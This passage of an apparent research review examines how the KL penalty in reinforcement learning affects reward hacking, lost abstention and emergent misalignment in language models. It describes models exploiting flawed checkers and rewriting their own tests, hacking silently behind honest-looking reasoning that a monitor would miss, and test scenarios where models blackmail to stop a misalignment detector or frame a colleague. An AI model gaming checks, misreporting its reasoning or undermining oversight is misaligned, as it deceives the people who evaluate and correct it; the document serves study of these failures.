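Neither Shi and colleagues nor Bottman and Oblomkov varied β, and Che and colleagues varied it only in simulation. Their experiments therefore can't show whether a stronger penalty would have preserved appropriate abstention in a language model. They do show that the reward and the training data can remove or restore such abstention while β stays at 0.001.

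Refusals of harmful requests may not disappear for the same reason. Shi and colleagues offered “I don't know” as an option on every training problem, and the reward favored guessing whenever a guess had a chance of being right. Mathematics training never presents a choice between refusing a harmful request and answering it, so it can affect safety only through the shared weights. Bottman and Oblomkov found strong spillover between programs that called for the same choice of verdict, but declining to help with a crime is a different decision from admitting that a sum can't be solved. None of the three studies tested harmful requests.

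Results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct suggest that mathematics training can affect refusals of unanswerable questions and refusals of harmful requests very differently. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the model lost nearly three quarters of its refusals on UMWP at β = 0.001. In Cho and colleagues' paired test, its harmful compliance rose by only 2.3 points, although β was ten times smaller. Cho and colleagues' run taught the model little mathematics, so part of the difference may reflect the amount of training. But the larger loss occurred with the stronger KL penalty, and it affected the behaviour that the reward directly discouraged.

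## The UK AI Security Institute's reward-hacking runs at three penalty strengths

Unlike the researchers who studied abstention, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) varied β in its study of reward hacking. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four language models on programming problems with deliberately flawed checkers, at β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02.

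The UK AISI team was reproducing a November 2025 Anthropic study. Anthropic had found that models which learned to exploit flaws in its coding environments also behaved badly on unrelated tasks, for example by sabotaging safety research. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Anthropic's models and training methods are private, so the team rebuilt the experiment with open models and tools.

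### How the runs worked

Two of the models were 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3 that had completed SFT for instruction following but not DPO or RL. The other two were the 20B and 120B GPT-OSS reasoning models, which OpenAI had already post-trained.

The researchers used only hard programming-contest problems, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 5%, so honest attempts rarely earned the reward. The model could more easily use one of three exploits, each of which made the checker report a pass whether or not the program solved the problem. The system prompt described the exploits and asked the model not to use them. The model earned 4 points for passing the tests and 1 for putting its reasoning in the right format.

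The team trained the models with DAPO, which normally has no KL penalty, so they added one for the runs at 0.005 and 0.02. The larger value is twenty times the β of R1-Zero and less than half the 0.05 that Chen and colleagues used in their ablation.

In a second set of runs, the models learned about the exploits from about 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, and the prompt didn't mention the exploits. All of these runs used β = 0, with two random seeds per model.

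### The penalty slowed hacking but rarely stopped it

All four models learned to hack under most of the three penalty strengths when the prompt described the exploits. In further runs on Olmo 32B, Golechha and colleagues tried β = 0.1 and several ways of describing the exploits. Lower values of β led to faster hacking.

A penalty of this size is a weak deterrent, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the reference model uses an exploit in one answer out of 1,000 and the trained model uses it every time. The divergence is then at least −log 0.001, or 6.9 nats. If a pass earns 1 point, a divergence of 6.9 nats subtracts 0.14 points at β = 0.02 and 0.69 at β = 0.1. Both are less than the reward, so hacking still gives a net gain when the model can hardly ever solve the problem honestly.

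### Misalignment at β = 0 and β = 0.02

The team started from Anthropic's six tests of misalignment and dropped two that gave misleading results for open models. One of the two required decoding a cipher, which most open models couldn't do. The team had Claude Opus 4.6 judge the remaining tests and told it to count only clear ill intent, because the original judges had sometimes mistaken gibberish or confusion for misalignment.

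Most of the misalignment appeared in two tests, Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes both as part of its own replication of Anthropic's work. In Monitor Disruption, the model learns that its company is about to introduce a system that can detect misaligned AI, and it has information it could use for blackmail to stop the introduction. In Frame Colleague, the model works as a trading assistant and can fabricate a violation by a human colleague, which would lead the firm to expand its AI trading. The other two tests ask open-ended questions, some of them from the original study of emergent misalignment by Betley and colleagues.

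The table gives the published rates as percentages. The first four rows are the runs that Golechha and colleagues identified as showing the most serious misalignment when the prompt described the exploits.

| Model | Source of the exploits | β | Overall | Betley questions | Alignment questions | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 0 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 18.0 |
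| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 0.02 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 18.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 0 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 0 | 6.4 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 27.0 |
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | Documents | 0 | 12.8 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | Documents | 0 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | Documents | 0 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | Documents | 0 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

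Each overall rate equals the sum of the four test rates divided by six, so the two dropped tests seem to count as zeros. An average of the four would be 1.5 times as high. The divisor doesn't affect comparisons between rows.

The rates for Olmo 7B don't support Golechha and colleagues' report of more misalignment without the KL penalty. The overall rate was 4.0% at β = 0 and 4.3% at β = 0.02, and the rate on Frame Colleague was 18% in both runs. The whole-number percentages suggest about 100 samples for each of the two scenario tests. If so, the standard error of the difference in the overall rate is about one point, and a true effect of two points in either direction would also fit the results.

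It is also somewhat unclear what the Olmo 7B figures compare. Asked by a reader about the chart of hacking rates, one of the researchers confirmed that Olmo 7B had not learned to hack at β = 0 with the exploits in the prompt. Yet the appendix on unfaithful reasoning reports similar hacking rates for this model at both values of β, so the team may have run it more than once. If the 4.0% comes from the run that never learned to hack, the comparison is little evidence of how the penalty changes the effects of hacking.

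The evidence for more misalignment at β = 0 comes mainly from Olmo 32B. In the further runs with different descriptions of the exploits, the three highest overall rates were:

- 8.6% at β = 0, with what appear to be subtle hints (27% on Monitor Disruption and 24% on Frame Colleague)
- 4.9% at β = 0, with the exploit code in the prompt (9% and 19%)
- 4.4% at β = 0.1, with the same hints as the first run (10% and 16%)

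With the same hints, the rate was almost twice as high without a penalty as at β = 0.1. On Monitor Disruption, the gap is about three standard errors if each test had 100 samples. But these are the highest rates from a large set of runs, and picking the highest exaggerates differences. The runs with these hints at β = 0.005 and 0.02 scored no higher than 4.4%, so misalignment did not fall steadily as β rose.

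### The baseline, the intervals and the number of runs

The team also trained models with the exploits disabled, to separate the effect of hacking from that of RL in general. Most of the models that could hack showed more misalignment than this baseline on Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague, but GPT-OSS 120B showed hardly any increase. Golechha and colleagues plot the baseline and the 95% confidence intervals but don't list their values.

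In the runs where the prompt described the exploits, the baseline used β = 0.02, so a hacking model at β = 0 differs from it in both the opportunity to hack and the lack of a penalty. A run at β = 0 with the exploits disabled would show how much the missing penalty contributes without any hacking. The runs with invented documents come closest to this, because their baseline used the same RL settings as the hacking runs. The baseline for Olmo 7B drifted slightly towards misalignment, which made the increase from hacking less clearly significant. This weakly suggests that RL at β = 0 can cause some harm without hacking, but there was no matching baseline with a penalty to compare it with.

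The confidence intervals cover only the noise in testing a model and leave out the large differences between training runs. The two seeds of Olmo 7B trained on the documents scored 65% and 39% on Frame Colleague with identical settings. Golechha and colleagues do not say how many seeds they used for the runs with exploits in the prompt, and they decline to claim that the penalty causes unfaithful reasoning because they had not repeated those runs with more seeds. They also chose each checkpoint by hand, just after hacking peaked.

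### Honest reasoning followed by an exploit

The penalty most clearly changed what the models wrote before they cheated. At β = 0, Olmo 32B usually discussed the exploit in its reasoning and then used it. At β = 0.02, it more often reasoned as if it were trying to solve the problem, then submitted code that exploited the checker. The researchers call this kind of mismatch between reasoning and output unfaithful reasoning. Olmo 7B showed the same pattern, even though the prompt in those runs stressed that the reasoning must match the answer.

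In *Preliminary investigation*, a June 2026 follow-up by the same researchers, UK AISI repeated the Olmo 32B comparison with three seeds, changing only the penalty. A language model judged whether the reasoning matched the code. In all three seeds, the reasoning was less faithful with the penalty. In one pair of runs on Qwen2.5-32B, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it.

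This is a proper ablation, and the repeated seeds make chance an unlikely explanation for the Olmo 32B result. The Qwen result shows that the penalty isn't the only cause. Another exception came when the team accidentally combined the invented documents with the prompt that describes the exploits. Olmo 32B hacked in those runs without mentioning it, and they seem to have used β = 0, as in the document experiments. The evidence from these runs is weaker because it comes from a search for hacking-related words rather than from a judge.

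### Why a penalty could hide the exploit

UK AISI's preferred explanation is that the penalty suppresses any mention of the exploit. The reward depends on the code and the format of the reasoning, not on its content. If the model can produce the exploit without planning it in writing, describing the plan honestly doesn't increase the reward. The reference model normally reasons about how to solve the problem, so the penalty pulls the trained model back towards that kind of reasoning.

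Whether the objective favours this outcome depends on how the penalty enters the training. Call an answer an open hack if the reasoning plans the exploit and a silent hack if it doesn't. Both earn the same reward, so the formula for the optimal model multiplies their probabilities by the same factor:

π*(open) / π*(silent) = π₀(open) / π₀(silent)

The optimal model keeps the reference model's ratio of open to silent hacks at any β above zero. Suppose the reference model plans the exploit in 2% of its answers and carries it out in half of those, and also uses the exploit in one in 1,000 answers that follow honest reasoning. Open hacks then make up 1% of all its answers and silent hacks about 0.1%. The optimal model would also hack openly about ten times as often as silently, so in this example the penalty would not make the hacking less open.

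GRPO, however, normally adds the penalty to the loss one token at a time. The gradient of each term reflects how probable that token is after the preceding text, but not how the token affects the penalty on later ones. In the example, planning the exploit adds −log 0.02, or 3.9 nats, to the penalty on the reasoning, while honest reasoning adds almost nothing. A sudden exploit after honest reasoning adds 6.9 nats to the penalty on the code, but that doesn't push the reasoning to be more open. Training can therefore settle on silent hacks even when open ones would diverge less from the reference model overall.

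Two of UK AISI's experiments support the idea that the KL penalty's pressure on the reasoning affects how faithful it is. When the researchers applied the penalty only to the final output, the share of unfaithful reasoning fell to about half. When they kept the full penalty but deducted 0.5 points for unfaithful reasoning, the reasoning became almost entirely faithful, although a successful hack earned 4 points. The pressure towards honest-looking reasoning is evidently weak enough for a small change in reward to overcome. At β = 0.02, the KL term made up only about 2–3% of the total loss.

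The team considered three other explanations:

- The starting model may have a strong habit of reasoning about real solutions. This could account for Qwen's high rate without a penalty.
- The model may have memorised the exploits. The same three work on every problem, so there is little to reason about. UK AISI doubts that this is the whole explanation, because Olmo 32B hacked with faithful reasoning at β = 0.
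- The model may work out the exploit in its internal activations. This is hard to tell apart from memorisation.

The penalty's effect could still require memorisation. When a reader deleted the reasoning of one of the released models, all 20 sampled answers still contained a hack, but the model did very badly at solving the problems. Models may also fail to mention simple exploits however they are trained. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often reveal hacks that take several steps of reasoning but frequently don't mention more direct ones.

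### What this means for oversight

In these runs, the KL penalty made it less useful to monitor a model's reasoning for signs of cheating, because it preserved the appearance of the reasoning while the behaviour changed. Olmo 32B exploited the checker at both β = 0 and β = 0.02, but a monitor would catch many of the hacks at β = 0 and miss many of those at β = 0.02.

Low drift can be misleading for the same reason. UK AISI found that the reasoning diverged much less when it was unfaithful than when the researchers had rewarded faithfulness. An exploit takes only a few lines of code, so a model can cheat on every problem while most of its text stays close to the reference model's. Developers would learn more by measuring drift separately for the reasoning and the answer, and by checking the submitted code with tests that the exploits can't pass.

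Some companies say they don't train on the content of the reasoning, so that it stays useful for monitoring. UK AISI argues that a KL penalty does put training pressure on that content, and that these companies should disclose whether they use one. It isn't publicly known whether the leading laboratories use one. The conditions for silent hacking could arise in their models, since Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini could nearly always find known exploits without written reasoning when UK AISI tested them. But the exploits in the training runs were few and simple, and an exploit that takes real planning would be harder to hide.

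### Does hiding the exploit reduce misalignment?

In the follow-up, models that hacked with faithful reasoning had about three times the misalignment rate of those that hacked with unfaithful reasoning. The higher rate appeared both at β = 0 and in the model with the full KL penalty plus a reward for faithfulness. The penalty alone therefore didn't protect against emergent misalignment, and any protection seems to have come through its effect on the reasoning.

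UK AISI suggests that a model that openly reasons about cheating learns more general bad behaviour, whereas one that hacks silently may only memorise the exploits. The difference could also come partly from the tests, since Golechha and colleagues point out that misalignment is harder to detect in a model that doesn't reason openly about its goals. If training has taught a model to make its reasoning look harmless, it may do the same during a test.

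Jose and Stastny provide independent evidence that hacking can cause some misalignment. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and on a control version with the flaws fixed, with five runs per condition. Misalignment rose as the models learned to hack, but not in runs where they never did. The effect was modest on some measures. Without the Monitor Disruption test, hacking raised the average score from 0.265 to 0.298 on a scale from 0 to 1. They don't report β, and their results don't settle the role of the penalty.

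The two studies got different results with inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt describes hacking as acceptable so that the model doesn't learn to associate it with being bad. It prevented most of the misalignment in Jose and Stastny's runs, as it had in Anthropic's. In UK AISI's runs on Olmo 7B, the highest rates on Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague occurred with inoculation prompts. Those runs used a KL penalty of β = 0.02, and Golechha and colleagues say they would expect somewhat more misalignment without a penalty. The runs were a poor test of inoculation prompting because there was so little misalignment to prevent.

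### Hacking without emergent misalignment at β = 0

Other researchers later trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, by RL alone on a wider range of flawed coding environments. They used no KL penalty, and neither the prompts nor any earlier training documents told the models about the exploits. Both models learned to hack, and also did so to some extent in new environments. Yet their scores on Anthropic's six misalignment tests stayed close to zero, except that Kimi occasionally failed Monitor Disruption, as it had before training.

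The result also counts against a simple link between reasoning openly about cheating and emergent misalignment. GPT-OSS often wrote in its reasoning that it would cheat, but it didn't become broadly misaligned. Kimi never said it would cheat, even though no penalty discouraged it from saying so. Both models did become misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on insecure code.

The researchers suggest that the models learned separate tricks instead of a general disposition to misbehave, though they say their RL may have been too weak to produce such a disposition. They ran no comparison with a penalty, so the study can't show what a larger β would have changed. It does show that a model can learn to exploit its checkers during RL at β = 0 and still display almost no emergent misalignment.

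## Other reward-hacking experiments that varied the penalty

In UK AISI's runs, the KL penalty affected how openly the models reasoned about their exploits more than whether they used them. Other experiments from 2026 tested the penalty on different tasks. The penalty made almost no difference when a model could rewrite its own test, but it prevented a collapse in accuracy when a language model judged the answers. In a small arithmetic model, it lowered accuracy by preserving errors that training would otherwise have removed. Whether a penalty helps seems to depend on how much reward a hack gets compared with an honest answer, and on how often the reference model already hacks.

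### A model that could rewrite its own test

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown-Code, a programming version of the Countdown number puzzles that Chen and colleagues used. The prompt contains a file for the solution and a test file, and the model is supposed to return both with the test unchanged. During training, the checker runs the solution against the returned test, so the model can earn the reward by rewriting the test. The researchers measured true accuracy with the original test and defined the hacking rate as the gap between the pass rates on the returned and original tests.

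The researchers first used SFT to train the model on answers written by OpenAI's o4-mini, 10% of which contained hacks. They then ran RL with GRPO at β = 0, 0.001 and 0.01. The hacking rate ended above 96% at all three values. Because a pass rate can't exceed 100%, true accuracy must have fallen from about 20% to below 4%.

The researchers' own method, VARL, cut the hacking rate to 1% and raised true accuracy to about 60%, nearly as high as in a run rewarded with the original test. VARL trains a second model, called a discriminator, to distinguish the model's answers from the demonstrations. An answer's reward is its pass or fail score multiplied by the discriminator's estimate of the probability that it is a demonstration. Hacking rose briefly around step 30 and then fell. Damani and colleagues suggest that once hacks became common, the discriminator learned to recognise them as the model's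 answers, so they received little reward. Adding the two scores worked less well than multiplying them, because a hacked answer still got the point for passing.

VARL is meant for human demonstrations, but here the demonstrations came from o4-mini and some of them were hacked, so it is unclear why hacking fell as low as 1%. If hacks made up 10% of the demonstrations and 1% of the model's answers, an ideal discriminator given only whether an answer was hacked would score a hacked answer at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) = 0.91 and an honest one at 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) = 0.48. That difference would push hacking back up towards 10%. The real discriminator read the returned files, so it may have rejected the model's hacks because they looked different from o4-mini's.

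### Why a hacked answer can have a low KL

Damani and colleagues argue that the penalty failed because training applies it token by token, whereas hacking is a property of the whole answer. A hacked answer can reuse most of the text that the reference model would have written, including the list of numbers, the file structure and much of the code. Tokens that both models would write with the same probability add nothing to the KL divergence. If the hack consists of one changed line, only the few tokens where the model chooses that line add much. The researchers give no measurements of the hacked answers' divergence to support this explanation.

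Summed over tokens, the penalty still covers the whole answer. The deeper problem is that KL divergence measures how improbable a change was under the reference model, not how much the change matters. Suppose the reference model solves a puzzle honestly 20% of the time, hacks the test 1% of the time and fails otherwise. A trained model can pass every time in two ways:

- It keeps the reference model's mix of 20 honest successes to one hack. The divergence is −ln 0.21, or 1.56 nats.
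- It hacks every time. The divergence is −ln 0.01, or 4.61 nats.

Both models get the full reward of 1, so the objective favours the mostly honest one, whose KL divergence is about 3 nats lower. But that difference changes the objective by only 0.03 at β = 0.01 and 0.003 at β = 0.001, so once training has found the hack, the penalty does little to move the model away from it. The hack is also easier to learn, because the same edit to the test works for every puzzle, while each honest solution requires a new search. On a puzzle that the model never solves honestly, even the best policy under the penalised objective uses the hack.

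The same values of β did have a visible effect when the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write stories. A stronger penalty kept the stories closer to human ones in features such as tone and pacing, but a judge preferred them to human stories less often. Style affects words throughout a text, so changing it can increase the divergence at many tokens. This may be why the penalty restrained style more than it restrained a short edit to a test.

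### Errors that work on every problem

With a pass/fail reward, the optimal model under a KL penalty has the same ratio of hacked to honest successes on each prompt as the reference model. This holds for any β above zero and follows from the formula used in the previous section for the ratio of open to silent hacks. Real training can end far from that optimum, as Countdown-Code shows. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, attribute the gap to the model using the same weights for every prompt.

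They tested this on a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could calculate the exact probability of every possible answer. The task was to multiply two digits between 2 and 9, which gives 64 prompts. Any two-digit string could be an answer. For each prompt, the checker accepted the correct product and one designated wrong answer. The researchers varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of accepted errors constant. Before RL, the model gave the correct answer 44% of the time, and an average of 12.8% of its accepted answers were wrong.

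A simplified calculation shows why sharing matters. Suppose the model gives a certain wrong answer with probability h on every prompt, a fraction u of the prompts accept it, and the model passes with probability V on each prompt. RL reinforces an answer in proportion to its reward minus the average reward. The wrong answer is therefore pushed up by 1 − V where the checker accepts it and down by V where the checker rejects it. Over all prompts, the push is

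h · [ u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V ] = h · (u − V)

The error grows when the share of prompts on which it is accepted exceeds the model's pass rate. The pass rate rises as the model improves, so an error can grow early in training and shrink later. If an error is accepted on every prompt, no prompt trains the model away from it. The researchers' full formula also accounts for how often the model gives the wrong answer on each prompt and how strongly an update on one prompt affects another. The formula covers only one effect of the shared weights, and the researchers found that the other effects were about as large.

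The measurements without a KL penalty broadly fit this account. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one prompt, the hacked share of accepted answers fell from about 13% to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97.4%. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 prompts, the hacked share averaged 16.0% and accuracy was 84.0%. The ten runs in this second case varied widely, with the hacked share ending below its starting level in five and above it in the other five. The hacked share grew much more clearly under GRPO, rising by 66 points for the error accepted on every prompt. When each prompt had its own copy of the network, the results no longer depended on how many prompts shared an error.

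The results also depended on the learning rate. At ten times the rate used in the main results, even errors that worked on only one prompt became more common, and accuracy fell to 27.5%. So we can't infer from the small model at what point a language model would begin to amplify a flaw in its checker.

### When preserving the reference model's mix helps

Li and colleagues then added a KL penalty to the runs in which each wrong answer worked on only one prompt. Without the penalty, training had suppressed these errors. Raising β to 0.3 returned the hacked share to its original level, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. With an average of 12.8% of accepted answers wrong, accuracy can't exceed about 87%, so most of the loss comes from preserving the original mix of right and wrong answers. The rest comes from answers that the checker rejected, because the penalty also limits how far the pass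 rate can rise.

The penalty helps in the opposite case, when the reference model's mix of honest and hacked successes is better than the one training would otherwise reach. For the error that worked on every prompt, GRPO without a penalty raised the hacked share of successes from about 13% to nearly 80%. A penalty strong enough to preserve the original mix would have prevented this. Li and colleagues didn't show this directly, because their runs with a penalty used a different training setup, in which that error became only slightly more common on average.

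*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes another case in which training worsened the mix of correct answers and hacks. After SFT on data that included hacks, 30.5% of the model's answers were correct, and a checker accepted 69.5%. GRPO raised acceptance to 99.4% while correctness fell to 2.2%, and the hacked share of accepted answers rose from 56.2% to 97.8%. All five runs showed the same pattern. If every prompt had kept its original mix, correctness would have risen along with acceptance. A penalty that preserved the mix would therefore have helped, although many of the accepted answers would still have been hacks. The experiment varied the SFT data and did not compare values of β.

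The hacked share pooled over all answers can rise even when the mix of hacks and genuine solutions on each prompt stays the same, because training raises the pass rate most on difficult prompts, where a larger share of the successes may be hacks. Li and colleagues calculated that this effect would add 5.7 points in their setting, far less than the rise in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*.

Li and colleagues suggest that studies may disagree about whether RL amplifies hacking because the flaws they study differ in type. Rewriting the test in Countdown-Code works on every puzzle, whereas a gap in one problem's tests helps only on that problem. Li and colleagues haven't tested this explanation on language models, but it would fit the result of Damani and colleagues, in which a hack that worked on every problem became dominant and a KL penalty with a β of at most 0.01 was too weak to stop it.

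The explanation also suggests that developers should first fix flaws that let the same error pass on every prompt. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to a checker that accepted both a universal error of this kind and errors specific to each prompt. The repairs removed the same number of wrongly accepted answers, but accuracy was higher when the universal error was removed, by 8 points at the usual learning rate and 38 points at a higher one.

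### A penalty that prevented a collapse

Ackermann and colleagues give the clearest example of a KL penalty reducing hacking on problems with known answers. They trained 0.5B and 1.5B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on the school word problems in GSM8K, using either a rule-based reward or scores from a judge. The judge, another copy of the 1.5B model, was given the correct solution and rated each answer's correctness from 1 to 5. Without regularisation, the 0.5B model learned to fool the judge with excessive brackets and invented tags.

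The table shows true accuracy in per cent. The last row is the researchers' alternative to the KL penalty, explained below.

| Training | Rules, 0.5B | Rules, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

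When the judge provided the reward, the 1.5B model's accuracy fell to 1.9% without a penalty but rose to 55.5% with one, though the published averages over three runs cover only the 0.5B model. The penalty raised that smaller model's accuracy by 3.5 points, which is only about one and a half standard errors. When rules provided the reward, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by almost 8 points and made little difference to the larger one.

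These results fit the idea that a penalty helps when the reference model is better than the model that training would otherwise produce. The 1.5B model started at 37.5% accuracy and fell to 1.9% when trained without a penalty. The 0.5B model started at only 3.0%, so keeping it close to its starting point offered little protection. But accuracy is only a rough guide, because the theory concerns the mix of honest and hacked successes, and a model can have low accuracy without hacking at all.

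The KL penalty also helped in the researchers' RLHF experiments. They trained models on general instructions with a learned reward model and tuned the strength of each method. GPT-4.1 Nano compared the models' answers with reference answers. With the penalty, the win rate rose from 12.8% to 16.9% at 0.5B, from 21.7% to 27.6% at 1.5B, and from 44.2% to 52.8% at 3B. These figures measure overall quality, so they don't show how much of the gain came from less hacking.

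### When a hack earns more than an honest answer

A judge with a graded scale can give a hack a higher score than an ordinary honest answer. In that case, the strength of the penalty affects even the optimal model. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a simple model of this problem. The base model almost always gives good answers but produces bad ones with a small probability ε, and the judge overrates each bad answer by giving it γ points more than a good one. Under the KL-regularised objective, the optimal share of bad answers is

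ε · exp(γ/β) / [ 1 − ε + ε · exp(γ/β) ]

For example, suppose that one answer in 1,000 is bad and the judge gives it an extra half point.

| β | Share of bad answers at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 12.9% |
| 0.05 | 95.7% |
| 0.01 | Practically 100% |

A fairly small change in β can therefore determine whether the penalty works. Bad answers become the majority once β falls below γ / ln((1 − ε)/ε), or about 0.07 in this example. If the base model gives bad answers less often, a weaker penalty is enough to keep them in the minority.

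With a pass/fail checker, by contrast, hacked and honest successes earn the same reward. The extra reward γ for hacking is then zero, so β doesn't change the ratio of hacked to honest successes at the optimum. This difference may be one reason the penalty had a large effect with Ackermann and colleagues' judge and almost none on Countdown-Code. But the experiments also differed in their models, tasks and values of β, and the larger model trained with the judge appears to have had only one run per method.

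Dandapanthula and colleagues also show why a judge can look reliable before training. If it is wrong about only one answer in 1,000, experts who check a few hundred ordinary answers may never see a mistake, even though RL can make that mistake common. The researchers propose that experts spend more of their time checking unusual answers that a model trained against the judge might produce. In experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), correcting the judge on such answers reduced hacking, while correcting it on ordinary answers did not.

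### Gradient regularisation and its limits

Ackermann and colleagues also tried to limit hacking without keeping the model close to its starting point. Their method, gradient regularisation, steers training away from solutions where a small change in the model would sharply change the reward. The reasoning is that similar answers should usually get similar rewards, so if an odd arrangement of brackets makes the judge's score jump, the judge is probably wrong.

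Each training step works as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights.
2. Move the weights a tiny distance along the gradient and calculate it again.
3. Use the difference between the two gradients to adjust the update, so that training favours regions where the gradient is small.

Gradient regularisation had the highest accuracy in every column of the table and the highest win rate at all three sizes in the general-instruction experiments. The GSM8K comparison may somewhat favour it, because the researchers took the KL strength from their RLHF experiments without tuning it for mathematics. They also tried two learning rates for gradient regularisation and for training without a penalty, but don't mention doing so for the KL runs.

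The theory behind the method assumes that answers are continuous and that the true reward changes smoothly, but neither assumption strictly holds for text. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could favour flat errors, where the false reward stays high when the answer changes slightly. A rewritten test that always passes may be such an error, since the hack can work with many different wordings. The GSM8K results therefore don't show that gradient regularisation would prevent the hacking in Countdown-Code.

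### Lowering β and resetting the reference

If the penalty restricts learning too much, a developer can lower β or periodically replace the reference model with the current one, as DeepSeek did for R1. By the calculation given for DeepSeek-R1, training for k periods and replacing the reference after each has the same optimum as training for one period with a fixed reference and a penalty of β/k. Ackermann and colleagues derived the same result but found that the two approaches can produce different models in practice.

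The researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts with a learned reward, and judged the summaries with a separate, larger reward model. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model won 62.2% of comparisons with reference summaries when the reference model for its KL penalty stayed fixed, and 78.1% when the reference model was reset. Resets also raised the win rates of two of the three other models by 8 to 16 percentage points, but slightly lowered that of Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 82.5% to 82.0%.

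Resetting the reference model improved quality more than lowering β did. With the Pythia model, a run with a fixed reference at β = 0.06 and a run with resets at β = 0.3 reached similar scores from the learned reward after 1,200 steps, roughly as the theory predicts, but the run with resets scored much higher on the separate quality measure. Gradually lowering β while keeping the original reference worked better than a constant β, but not as well as resets.

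According to the researchers, training continues to improve the solution after the reward has levelled off. The gradient becomes smaller, and the reward model scores the model's answers more accurately. A reset makes the improved model the new reference, and the relatively strong penalty keeps the model close to it during further training. A weak penalty towards the original model doesn't do this. Resetting before these improvements have happened could therefore lose much of the benefit.

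DeepSeek's resets may therefore have done more than weaken the penalty. They allowed more total drift, but they could also have kept each stage of training near a useful solution. Ackermann and colleagues tested resets only in RLHF with learned rewards, so we don't know whether resets reduced hacking in R1's training on checkable problems. Resets also did slightly worse than an ordinary KL penalty for two of the three models trained on general instructions.

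### Hacking in released models

Developers of released models differ in whether they use a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among the models trained without one, and Kimi K2 among those trained with one. Their training also differs in other ways, so comparing how often these models cheat wouldn't isolate the penalty's effect.

Cheating also makes it harder to compare what models can do. In Countdown-Code, a model judged by the tests it returned would seem to solve almost every puzzle, but it solved fewer than 4% by the original tests. A benchmark with a similar flaw could make the model that hacks most look the most capable.

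If a developer doesn't disclose β, outsiders can't tell whether the KL penalty was strong or weak. Knowing β would help explain a model's behaviour, but it wouldn't be enough on its own. At β = 0.001, Damani and colleagues' model hacked more than 96% of the time with the ordinary reward and 1% of the time with VARL. Attributing a released model's cheating to its KL settings would require an ablation of β.
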